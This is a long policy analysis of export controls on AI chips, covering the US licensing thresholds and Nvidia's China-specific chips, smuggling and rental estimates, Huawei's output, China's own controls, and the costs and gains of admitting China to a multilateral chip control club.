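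China's new rules could also make it harder for other governments to check how Chinese buyers use imported goods. Chinese companies need the Ministry of Commerce's approval to cooperate with a foreign government's inspection, according to the University of Cologne's *China's export control of dual-use items* (2026). China had already resisted such checks in the 1970s.

Chinese diplomats have criticised export controls at the United Nations. In 2021, 2022 and 2024 the General Assembly adopted Chinese resolutions against "undue restrictions" on developing countries' access to technology for peaceful purposes. In 2022 China suggested there might be alternatives to the existing clubs, but the 2024 resolution was milder. Yet in *China's Export Controls* (2021), China's State Council Information Office called export controls "a standard international practice".

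### Drone parts and Russia's arms industry

On 18 November 2026 China began to require licences for exports of certain drone engines, electric motors, speed controllers and radio modules. Russia uses some of these engines in the Shahed attack drones that it assembles at Alabuga, in Tatarstan, according to The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026). Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, thanked China and said Ukraine had given it details of the components and their manufacturers, and was counting on strict enforcement. He said some critical drone parts were still uncontrolled.

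The rules took effect on the day Vladimir Putin arrived in Shenzhen to meet Xi Jinping and Donald Trump, so China may have intended them partly as a diplomatic gesture. They let Chinese officials decide each case rather than prohibiting sales to Russia, and it will take some months of trade figures to show whether officials refuse many.

China's earlier record gives reason for caution. Bloomberg reported this spring that nearly 90 per cent of the restricted technology Russia obtains comes from China, up from 80 per cent a year before. Its sources relied on unpublished data, and the figure is a share, so it could rise even if the total supply fell. It also combines goods made in China with Western goods that Chinese traders resell, and China would have to control both to cut off Russia's supply.

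In *A Marriage of Convenience?*, a study for the American research group C4ADS, Maggard (2026) describes Russian-Chinese cooperation that goes beyond the sale of parts. Russian companies turn to Chinese partners for chip design and production, computer-controlled machine tools and manufacturing skills. State arms companies in the two countries also research weapons together, and specialists linked to China's arms industry publish papers with staff and students at Russian universities.

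Maggard also finds that China appears to limit this cooperation when it does not serve China's technological ambitions. He argues that China needs Western markets, capital and technology more than it needs Russia, and recommends that the United States deal with the two governments separately. China can easily adjust its support for Russia through the licences for drone parts, since officials can approve or delay shipments without announcing a change of policy.

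## Controls on AI chips and who takes part in them

No export control club covers AI chips, which are processors built to train or run large AI models. The United States restricts their export under its own law, with China as the main target. Japan and the Netherlands restrict some of the equipment used to make them, and the EU and Britain have required licences for advanced chips since late 2025. These governments have not agreed on a list of AI chips, do not have to tell each other when they refuse a licence for them, and cannot veto each other's sales.

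### Who makes the parts

An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which store data and feed it to the processor quickly. A few companies dominate each step of production.

| Step | Main companies | Home country |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the chip | Nvidia, AMD | United States |
| Making the processor and packaging it with memory | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Making high-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
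| Making EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Making other chipmaking machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |

*AI Chip Components*, a database from the American research group Epoch AI, tracks advanced wafers, packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the critical inputs to AI chips. TSMC supplies the wafers and the packaging.

The United States does not need Taiwan's consent to stop TSMC from sending Nvidia chips to China. It claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology, and TSMC's factories depend on American machines and software. Since June 2025, Taiwan has also used its own law to restrict sales to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, and to the chipmaker SMIC.

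### Chips designed to fit under the limits

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began to require a licence to sell China any chip that reached both of two thresholds. The first was a processing power score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations the chip could perform each second by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips.

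Nvidia's A100 performed 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gave it a score of 4,992, and exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia therefore made a version for China, the A800, with the same processing power but a data transfer speed of 400 gigabytes per second. The A800 reached only one of the limits, so Nvidia could sell it without a licence. The slower connection somewhat hindered the training of large models, which takes thousands of chips working together, but buyers could still build powerful systems.

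The bureau closed this gap in October 2023. It dropped the limit on data exchange, so the A800 needed a licence for its processing power alone. It also began to count performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area, to stop buyers from assembling the same power out of many small chips. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 2,368, below the 2,400 at which a chip of its density needed a licence. Its fast memory made it useful for running trained models. China imported almost $18 billion worth, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

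The United States took a year to restrict the A800, and Nvidia quickly found another gap in the rules. Even so, a government acting alone could revise its limits much faster than Wassenaar's members could have by consensus.

### Equipment and memory

The 2022 rules also restricted American chipmaking equipment and barred American citizens from helping advanced chip factories in China. Chinese companies could have replaced much of the equipment with Dutch and Japanese machines, so the United States pressed both governments to follow. Both did so in 2023, without naming China in their rules. Japan began to require licences for 23 types of equipment in July, and the Netherlands did the same in September for ASML's more advanced immersion machines, which print chip patterns with light shone through water.

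The following month the United States extended its own rules to some older ASML machines. The Dutch government took over licensing these machines in September 2024, which let ASML apply to it instead of the US government.

In December 2024 the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China, including memory that South Korean companies made with American technology. It also extended its re-export controls to more foreign chipmaking equipment, but exempted equipment from Japan and the Netherlands, which had adopted their own controls. Governments that matched American policy could keep control of licensing their own companies' exports.

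According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Trump administration officials later negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to limit the maintenance that Tokyo Electron and ASML staff do on machines already in China. Unlike a refusal to sell new machines, such restrictions can affect a factory's output years after it bought its equipment. In *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2026), Chen and Tozzi argue that the United States still needs to rally its partners to keep this equipment from China.

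### What American companies may sell to China

American policy on the chips themselves changed several times in 2025. In April the Trump administration required a licence to export the H20 chip to China, and in July it dropped its objection to the sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal with China over rare-earth magnets. China then restricted imports of the H20.

In December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which scores about 15,800, more than three times the 2022 limit. In January 2026 the bureau began to consider applications case by case for chips up to the level of the H200 and AMD's MI325X. Until then it had refused almost all of them.

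According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), applicants had to show that the sales would not leave American customers short of chips, that the Chinese buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent American laboratory had tested the product. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips for China first had to enter the United States, where they were subject to a 25 per cent tariff.

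The rule also capped sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* reports an estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that the cap allowed about 900,000 H200-equivalents. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) put the total at up to one million.

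By May 2026, companies had applied to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and the bureau had approved more than 879,000, according to licensing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee published in November in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the US government lists as Chinese military companies. Nvidia received permission to sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

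The records list these transactions as "Approved, not shipped", and far fewer chips seem to have reached mainland China. Beijing wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that in August it began to admit limited numbers of H200s under its own import licences, but most of each company's American allowance had to stay outside the mainland. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 chips had entered mainland China by November.

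Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, then stopped shipping them without saying why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At about $30,000 each, that would be some 80,000 chips. The same article cites a Reuters report that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Those would have cost about $18 billion, so the 600,000 figure seems too high unless Nvidia had sold most of them in earlier quarters.

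American companies can still apply to sell chips to China up to the level of Nvidia's H200, but not Nvidia's newer generations. For now, China's import policy limits this trade more than American licensing does. COCOM never faced this situation, since the countries it targeted generally wanted more technology than its members would sell.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could often rent chips that it could not buy. A data centre in Malaysia, for example, could install Nvidia's best chips and let a customer in Beijing use them over the internet. This was generally legal if neither the owner of the chips nor its parent company was based in China.

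A new American rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre worldwide that will provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that the aim is to stop these companies from training advanced models on rented American chips. The bureau will decide applications case by case.

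The threshold is a combined score of 12 million, or about 760 H200s, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A Norwegian data centre could rent 500 H200s to Chinese companies without a licence under this rule, but would need one for 1,000. The bureau counts sites that work together over a network as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the chips between them. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after buying the chips.

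Data centres that already exceeded the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The law firm Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals contestable.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what an online shop or social network shows each user. ByteDance and Alibaba both run such systems, so a data centre may have to find out what a customer is using the chips for. The customer has a reason to say they are for recommendations.

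The rule also requires licences for all exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. The bureau threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the American export control system.

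The same document formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. That rule would have introduced licensing for AI chips worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Under the new rule, the United States still claims authority over advanced chips made abroad with its technology, wherever they are going.

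According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule. It took effect on the day of publication, and the bureau is accepting comments until January 2027.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is the closest thing to an export control club for AI chips. The United States launched the group in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Early signatories of its declaration included Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia, Israel and Singapore. The declaration is a political statement about investment, supply chains and protecting sensitive technology. It contains no control list and does not require members to report export licences they refuse, and the group does not appear to have adopted any export controls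 since.

Membership did not exempt Singapore from the November rule. In 2022, Wolf and Weinstein proposed a club that would exempt its members from licences if they adopted common controls. Such a club would have given Singapore a reason to tighten its own checks.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

Smugglers usually order servers through a company in a third country and send them on to China. In the largest American case, prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to an intermediary. The indictment states that servers worth $510 million reached China and suggests that the real amount was larger.

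Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought China as much computing power as 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about a third of China's total. The 90 per cent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the upper end most of China's AI computing power would have been smuggled.

The researchers estimated this figure in two ways. First, they added up the chips mentioned in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases to get a central estimate of 530,000. Second, they multiplied the number of dealers in China by the volume each was likely to sell, which gave 700,000. They averaged random draws from the two models to get the combined estimate.

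The two results agree, which is encouraging, but both depend on guesses about quantities nobody has observed. In the first calculation, the researchers assumed that investigators detect about a quarter of diverted chips, partly because that is the detection rate for tax evasion. The second follows a method that CNAS developed. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' stock figures implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS warned that the data were probably unreliable.

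China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would explain the difference, but the customs records do not show which servers contained restricted chips.

Megaspeed, a company registered in Singapore with close ties to China, shows how hard it can be to tell smuggling from renting. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented some to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. When Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's data centres at the US government's request, it could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of them at other warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. C4ADS (2026) traced diverted chips in six months of government records and judged that public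 documents almost certainly understate the problem.

Chinese-owned companies can also buy chips inside the United States, where the sale is not an export. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) identified at least two Nvidia customers in California that have Chinese owners.

Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together provide almost half of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. If he is right, the November rule addresses a large part of China's supply, since earlier controls on physical exports did not stop most rentals.

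### What China makes for itself

Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million, according to a study by Epoch AI. Nvidia's chips are much more powerful, so Huawei's output is equivalent to only 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. The estimate leaves out smaller Chinese designers such as Cambricon.

If most of the 879,000 chips that the United States had approved for China were H200s or AMD's equivalent, they would provide roughly as much computing power as Huawei's output for the year. China's total supply therefore depends heavily on whether it uses the licences.

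The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reached a similar result earlier by assuming that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025 and two million in 2026. It described the 2025 figure, twice the highest public estimate, as very aggressive. Epoch AI has since estimated that Huawei made 800,000 that year. Forecasters had underestimated Huawei's chip production, but not how far behind it would remain in total computing power.

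In 2025 SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC would soon be able to make enough processors for Huawei. High-bandwidth memory is now the main constraint on production. About 510,000 of the chips Huawei is making in 2026 rely on foreign memory that it stockpiled or that smugglers brought in. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028.

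The memory gap is closing as the Chinese manufacturer CXMT expands. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. By then the weakness of Huawei's processors will matter more, because SMIC cannot buy EUV machines and China is unlikely to have its own before 2030.

Huawei has still become the largest source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. It has sold little abroad. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered a few thousand older chips to buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but had completed no deals. China has so much unmet demand at home that it could not currently replace American chips in other countries on a large scale.

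### China's own controls

China has more power over materials than over finished chips. It refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets for electric motors and precision machines. In April 2025, soon after new American tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them.

That October, China announced export controls on five more rare earths and soon suspended them. They included a re-export rule that would have applied to foreign products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value, so a Dutch lithography machine could have needed a Chinese licence, just as it may need an American one. China also said it would review exports for making advanced chips case by case. The licensing requirements it introduced in April remained in force.

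On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government published draft rules that would control exports of 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, AI agents and large computing clusters. A Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted model on servers abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website or app, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology that is already public. Until the final rules take effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

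The draft does not restrict the kind of remote access that the United States restricted a month later. Each government's position makes sense, because American officials fear that Chinese companies will train models on rented chips, while Chinese companies earn money when foreigners pay to use theirs.

### Whether the controls are easier to maintain than COCOM's

Lind and Mastanduno argue that cooperation against China will be harder than cooperation in COCOM, mostly for political and economic reasons. China threatens most American allies less directly than the Soviet Union did, and they trade with it far more. Controls also tend to spread to more goods over time, which makes them harder to enforce and gives governments more reason to defect. When the United States then punishes foreign companies for weak enforcement, it damages the alliances it depends on.

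American controls have expanded much as they predict, from chips to equipment, memory, maintenance and rented computing power. The November rule also threatens countries that tolerate evasion, which is the sort of pressure they warn about. But the expansion has not been steady. The United States abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule and approved exports to China of chips it had refused for three years, and the allies had little part in either decision.

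The opposite argument is that only a few companies make the essential goods. Firms in many countries could supply the machine tools and computers that COCOM restricted, whereas only ASML makes EUV machines, and its customers need its engineers to keep them running. Huawei's small share of world AI chip output suggests that controls on such equipment have worked, although Chinese chipmakers would probably have trailed Nvidia for some years even without them.

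Finished chips are much harder to control than the machines that make them. Nvidia sells millions a year, a single server is small enough to travel as ordinary freight, and a customer can use that server from another continent. The smuggling estimates resemble COCOM's record in this respect, but China is a more capable buyer than the Soviet Union was. Lind and Mastanduno point out that Chinese companies, unlike Soviet factories, have absorbed foreign technology and developed it further. They also doubt that a permanent technological lead would be enough, since the Soviet Union remained a dangerous military rival while its technology lagged.

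Because there are few suppliers, the controls also depend more on each supplier's government. If the Netherlands began licensing EUV machines for China, the United States could not make up for it by persuading another government. It could threaten to cut off ASML's access to American parts, but the factories that make Nvidia's chips also need ASML's machines.

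## What admitting China to an AI chip control club would gain and cost

Governments that wanted to control AI chips together could try to keep the chips from China. Or they could try to keep large numbers of chips from unmonitored data centres and from third parties, meaning other governments, companies and armed groups that the members distrust. Whether China could be a member depends mostly on which aim they choose.

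A club meant to restrict China's access to AI chips could not admit China and keep that purpose. China would not refuse chips to its own companies, and it could use a veto over the control list to stop the other members from extending the controls. If the club copied Wassenaar's rules, members would also stop telling each other about their sales to China, because Wassenaar members report only sales to non-members. A club meant to restrict third parties' access would have a reason to admit China, since buyers that the members refuse could otherwise order Chinese chips.

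A state can belong to one club while another club restricts sales to it, as the Soviet Union's membership in the nuclear export control club showed. But the Soviet Union already had its own reactors and bombs, so it gave up little by helping to keep them from others. Chinese companies cannot get enough AI chips, and the United States would be asking China to refuse to supply them to third parties.

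### Proposals for a chip club

Most published proposals are for a club aimed at China. Wolf and Weinstein, for example, propose a group of technologically advanced democracies. *COCOM 2.0* (Bhandari, 2024) considers how a new group based on COCOM could help American allies and technology companies find common ground on recent American controls. An article in China-US Focus, however, questions whether a group on COCOM's model is feasible now.

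James Lewis, in his notes for CSIS, would admit only countries that make the technology and share political principles, because a small group reaches agreement more easily. He also thinks the members need a problem they all want to solve, and that preserving American dominance is not one. He suggests they focus on China's predatory trade, theft of intellectual property and coercion of other countries, which would rule China out as a member.

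The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress, would have the United States work with its partners to apply American restrictions to their exports of chipmaking equipment. If they did not agree within 150 days, the United States could impose controls alone. Lewis notes in CEPA's *The MATCH Act and Multilateral Cooperation* that the Wassenaar negotiations took almost three years. He also doubts that threats will persuade European governments, whose main security problem is Russia.

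Other proposals focus more on how chips are used than on which country has them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would set safety and security standards for training the most advanced AI models and check whether countries followed them. Members would refuse to supply a country with large quantities of the best chips until the agency found it compliant.

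Belfield gives two reasons why chips suit such an agreement. New generations appear so quickly that a country cannot rely on a stockpile for long. The supply chain is also unusually concentrated. Many steps in making AI chips have one to three manufacturers, compared with 6 to 59 for each dual-use item on the nuclear club's list.

He accepts that including every country that develops advanced AI would reduce the risk of one undercutting the others on safety. But he expects American allies to run the system without China, because of general hostility between the United States and China, Chinese objections to the chip controls, and Western fears of espionage. He argues that China would still be better off than under the existing controls, since it would at least have a way to regain access to the chips. That offer was more attractive in 2024, when the United States refused China almost all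 advanced chips. American officials now approve many applications to export chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 without asking China to accept any safety standard.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a plan that depends more on Chinese cooperation. They fear that developers will lose control of very powerful AI systems, and want governments to be able to stop any training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power. They would combine export controls with production limits, a chip registry and checks on customers. The production limits would achieve little if Chinese factories were exempt.

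### What the members could gain

The most direct gain would be a Chinese commitment to control its own chip exports. Lewis writes that Wassenaar's founders could dismiss Chinese membership in the 1990s because China was a small producer, which it no longer is. Its production of AI chips, however, is still relatively small. Huawei's output this year is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's in computing power, and the company has sold little abroad.

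The gain would therefore come mostly in later years, as Chinese production grows. But if the club waits until then to admit China, China may have less reason to make concessions once it can sell chips widely. American leverage over Russia similarly weakened once Russia had joined Wassenaar.

China is also creating legal powers it would need as a member. Its draft export controls of October 2026 cover chip design, large computing clusters and AI models, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026).

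If each member made its own licensing decisions, though, China could still sell to a buyer that another member had refused, as Germany did when Aixtron supplied the institute in Hebei. As a member, China might have to report such a sale, which would then count as undercutting rather than backfilling, but it could still approve it. China built reactors in Pakistan while it was a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which suggests that it would sometimes undercut other members for a close partner.

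China and the other members would use denial notices to tell each other which buyers they had refused. There is little reason to expect much from this, since many members of the older clubs sent notices late or never. Governments can also share information without a club, as Ukraine did when it told China about the parts in Russian drones.

A club that included China might also look less like an American alliance. European governments made this argument in 1994 for admitting Russia. Belfield expects critics to compare his agreement with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they accuse of unfairly letting only some countries have a dangerous technology. China has won votes at the United Nations with similar complaints about export controls.

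However, Israel and Singapore copied most or all of Wassenaar's dual-use list while China was outside the group. They may have cared more about keeping access to Western technology than about who wrote the list. A chip club could probably attract such countries without China if its members made most of the chips.

Members might also hope that China would limit its mineral controls if they limited their own chip controls. The United States and China already make such exchanges directly, as they did in 2025 over Nvidia's H20 chip and rare-earth magnets. SIPRI warns that both governments damage trust this way, China by imposing and withdrawing controls suddenly and the United States by using controls to win trade concessions.

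A club could make these exchanges more durable only if China accepted a specific promise about minerals. Ordinary membership leaves each state free to control whatever it likes, which is why EU countries could add quantum computers to their list without agreement at Wassenaar. Re-export controls would need a separate promise. Galeev and Sastry point out that the United States was the only one of COCOM's seventeen members to impose them. But a club with China would have two members claiming authority over other members' exports. Each of the two could exempt other members' products, as the United States did for Japanese and Dutch chipmaking equipment in 2024.

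### What the members could lose

A Chinese veto over the control list would probably do more harm in a chip club than Russia's has done in Wassenaar. Russia makes few advanced chips, whereas China wants to buy them, make them and eventually export them, so almost every new entry on the list would affect China.

The nuclear club is a more hopeful precedent because it has kept its list up to date with both China and Russia as members. But a chip club would have to update its list much more often, and the newest entries would tend to cover products China was still trying to make.

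Sharing denial notices with China could help Chinese companies find customers. Russia reportedly wanted other members' notices for this purpose in 1996. If the United States refused to let a data centre in the Gulf buy 20,000 Nvidia chips, a notice naming the buyer, the quantity and the intended use would give Huawei most of what it needed to make an offer. Huawei has few chips to spare now, but both this risk and the gain from covering Chinese exports would grow as it produced more.

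The notices could also reveal intelligence. The United States often refuses a sale because it has learned something about the buyer or an intermediary, and some of those intermediaries are Chinese. The risk of revealing intelligence was one of the objections to admitting China to the missile club.

Admission would not by itself reduce the American lead in AI, because the United States could keep its own restrictions on China, as it did on Russia after 1996. The lead would shrink if the United States relaxed those restrictions to persuade China to join. It could also do so without getting any commitment about what China itself exports, as COCOM's members did when they created the "green line."

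How much a concession would give away depends on how much chips matter. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint, because developers increasingly improve their models through more efficient methods. It cites China's DeepSeek, which released a competitive model at much lower cost than its American rivals. But American companies can use efficient methods too, and apply them on more chips. Chatham House also accepts that the controls have limited Chinese companies' computing power. Selling China more chips would therefore probably narrow the gap between Chinese and American companies, though by less than a comparison of chip numbers suggests.

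The members would also struggle to undo China's admission if it proved a mistake, as Wassenaar's members have found with Russia. Scowcroft's *Export Controls Beyond Security* treats proposals for a "Wassenaar minus one" as a sign that agreement among all suppliers is becoming less realistic. A new club could write an expulsion rule into its founding text, but it would have to do so before China had a vote on it.

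### How much agreement the club would need

A calculation shows when admitting China would block more sales. Suppose that the members supply a share *m* of the world's AI chips and China supplies the rest, *c*. Suppose also that the members refuse all buyers of concern (here, third parties, not Chinese companies) and China refuses none. If these buyers order from each supplier in proportion to its output, the members block a share *m* of the orders.

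After China joins, suppose that all the suppliers refuse only the buyers on whom they agree. If those buyers place a share *q* of the orders of concern, the club blocks (*m* + *c*)*q*. Admission then helps if

(*m* + *c*)*q* > *m*.

If the members supply 90 per cent of the chips and China 10 per cent, the members block 90 per cent of orders before China is admitted. Admission helps only if the members and China agree to block buyers who together place more than 90 per cent of orders. If the members supply 60 per cent and China 40 per cent, the agreement must cover more than 60 per cent of orders. Counting only Nvidia and Huawei, China's present share is just under 4 per cent, so the agreement would need to cover more than 96 per cent.

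The calculation so far assumes that a buyer refused by the members gets no chips. If China instead replaces a share *b* of the refused sales, the members block only *m*(1 − *b*), and admission helps if (*m* + *c*)*q* exceeds that. The table gives the share of orders on which the club would have to agree for admission to help.

| Members' share and China's share | No backfilling | China replaces half of refused sales | China replaces nine-tenths |
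|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | More than 90% | More than 45% | More than 9% |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | More than 60% | More than 30% | More than 6% |

Even a small supplier can replace many refused sales if the buyers of concern are a small part of the market. Suppose they want 5 per cent of the world's chips, and China makes 10 per cent. To fill a tenth of their orders, in line with its market share, and replace half of what the members refuse, China would have to sell them 2.75 per cent of world output, or a little over a quarter of its production. It could do that, but for now its own companies would have to go without those chips, so backfilling on this scale is unlikely.

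Past disagreements suggest that *q* could easily fall below 90 per cent. Wassenaar's members quickly agreed on rules for missiles that terrorists might fire at airliners, but they disagreed about Iran, which Russia regarded as a normal customer. Few terrorist groups could use thousands of AI chips, so the likely buyers are governments and large companies. China has close ties with some of the governments that Western members most want to refuse, including Russia's.

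The calculation also shows why China does not fit a club aimed at China. Suppose Chinese companies did count as buyers of concern and placed half of the orders. China would never agree to refuse them, so *q* could not exceed 50 per cent. Without backfilling, admission would reduce the share of blocked orders in both cases.

The most doubtful assumption is that the old members would lower their standards to whatever China accepted. Under national discretion, they could keep refusing everyone they had refused before. Without backfilling, the club would then block *m* + *cq*, which is never less than *m*. If the old members' share were 0.9 and China's 0.1, and they agreed on half the orders, the club would block 95 per cent if the old members kept their own controls and only 50 per cent if they dropped them.

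Whether American allies would keep their own controls depends on their laws and on competition. In 2000 some allies could control only goods on the common lists. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* finds that allies can now generally introduce some controls on advanced chips and equipment outside the existing clubs, though they also need the will and the staff to enforce them. A government would find it harder to keep refusing a profitable order once a fellow member had approved a similar one.

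### Voting and suspension

If the club decided by majority vote, China could not block an addition to the control list alone. In a club of ten that needed seven votes to change its list, China would have to persuade three other members to oppose the change. Some international bodies that deal with dangerous technology already vote on important matters. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, chooses the agency's head by a two-thirds majority.

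Outvoting China would not ensure that it enforced a control, because each member would still issue its own licences. China could interpret the control very narrowly or approve every licence application. In 1987, the National Academies warned of such lax enforcement in COCOM.

The United States might also lose votes, which is partly why American officials valued consensus in the older clubs. One compromise would require two-thirds of the votes to add an item and a larger majority to remove one. This would favour the stricter members, so China would probably demand something in return.

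The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty banning such weapons, suspended some of Syria's rights and privileges after Syria used chemical weapons and failed to comply with inspections. A chip club could follow this precedent by suspending a member's vote and its access to denial notices while leaving its duties in place. The other members would need the power to do this without the accused member's consent.

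Suspension would protect the club's information and its list, but it would not make the suspended state control its exports. Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, after it stopped inspections. Russia and the United States said they would still respect the limits on warheads, but each was less able to check the other's compliance. A suspended China might likewise keep or abandon its promises about chips, and the other members would have fewer ways to find out.

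### A smaller group inside the club

Members that wanted stricter controls could form a core group without China and continue to restrict sales to it, while a wider club that included China handled exports to third parties. Ford proposed something similar for Wassenaar. The countries that control essential steps in chip production are few enough to meet separately, and Lewis thinks a small group would agree more easily.

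The club would still have to decide who bears the cost of the controls. Park (2026) argues in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that the United States must acknowledge and offset the uneven costs that its controls impose on allied economies. A country that mainly sells China chipmaking machines loses different business from one that sells it memory chips, and either could lose more than the United States does.

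China would know that the core group existed and was aimed at China. Russia already has a similar complaint about Wassenaar. China might accept the arrangement if the wider club gave it something useful, as the Soviet Union accepted the nuclear club, but it would have little reason to if its only role were to refuse customers.

### Limits on shared information

A club could reduce the risk from denial notices by having a secretariat hold them instead of sending them to every member. When China received an application from a data centre in another country, it would ask the secretariat whether any member had refused the same buyer. The secretariat would answer yes or no and, if yes, put the two governments in touch.

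China would then learn only about buyers that had already approached a Chinese company, so it could not use the notices to find new customers. It might still learn that a customer had few other sellers and so would accept a higher price. The secretariat would have to require evidence of a real application. Otherwise, a member could submit a long list of names to find out whom the others had refused. Buyers could also apply through new companies that did not match any notice.

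Hiding all the details would go too far, because a government cannot use country totals, like those Wassenaar's members exchange for most dual-use goods, to stop an individual buyer. If officials could ask the secretariat about a named buyer, they would still get the part of the notice they need to decide on a licence.

### Promises without a seat

China could also promise to control its chip exports without joining a club, much as Albania and Montenegro promised to follow the Australia Group's rules. China would gain no veto and no access to denial notices, and existing members would not have to agree on its admission. The United States could make a matching promise. For example, both countries could promise to require a license for every large sale of AI chips to a third country and to publish the totals.

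China's earlier promises about missiles show the weakness of this approach, since reports of doubtful sales continued after China made them.

Outsiders would therefore want some way to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 technical methods and finds that those a treaty would most need are the least developed. A meter built into each chip could count its computations, but it would take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If work began now, such meters could support an agreement in the early to mid-2030s.

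Simpler methods are available sooner. Inspectors can find a large data centre by its electricity use, though that alone does not show whether the centre is training AI or simulating the climate. Software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy when the operator cooperated, but nobody has tested it systematically against operators who try to hide their work. These methods might confirm that a country had declared its largest sites, but they would not show where a Chinese exporter had sent every shipment.

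Ansari adds that hardware checks are practical only while a few companies make the chips, and that this period is ending. By the time the meters are ready, more Chinese factories may be making advanced chips without them.

### What an old limit would still control

An existing list entry would remain useful even if China could veto changes to it. If the club adopted the American limit of 2022, a processing power score of 4,800, and China then blocked every change, the entry would still cover the H200, which scores about 15,800, and every faster chip that follows. It would become stricter over time as ordinary products passed the limit, as happened with office computers under COCOM. China might then ask for a change, and the United States could use its own veto to get something in return.

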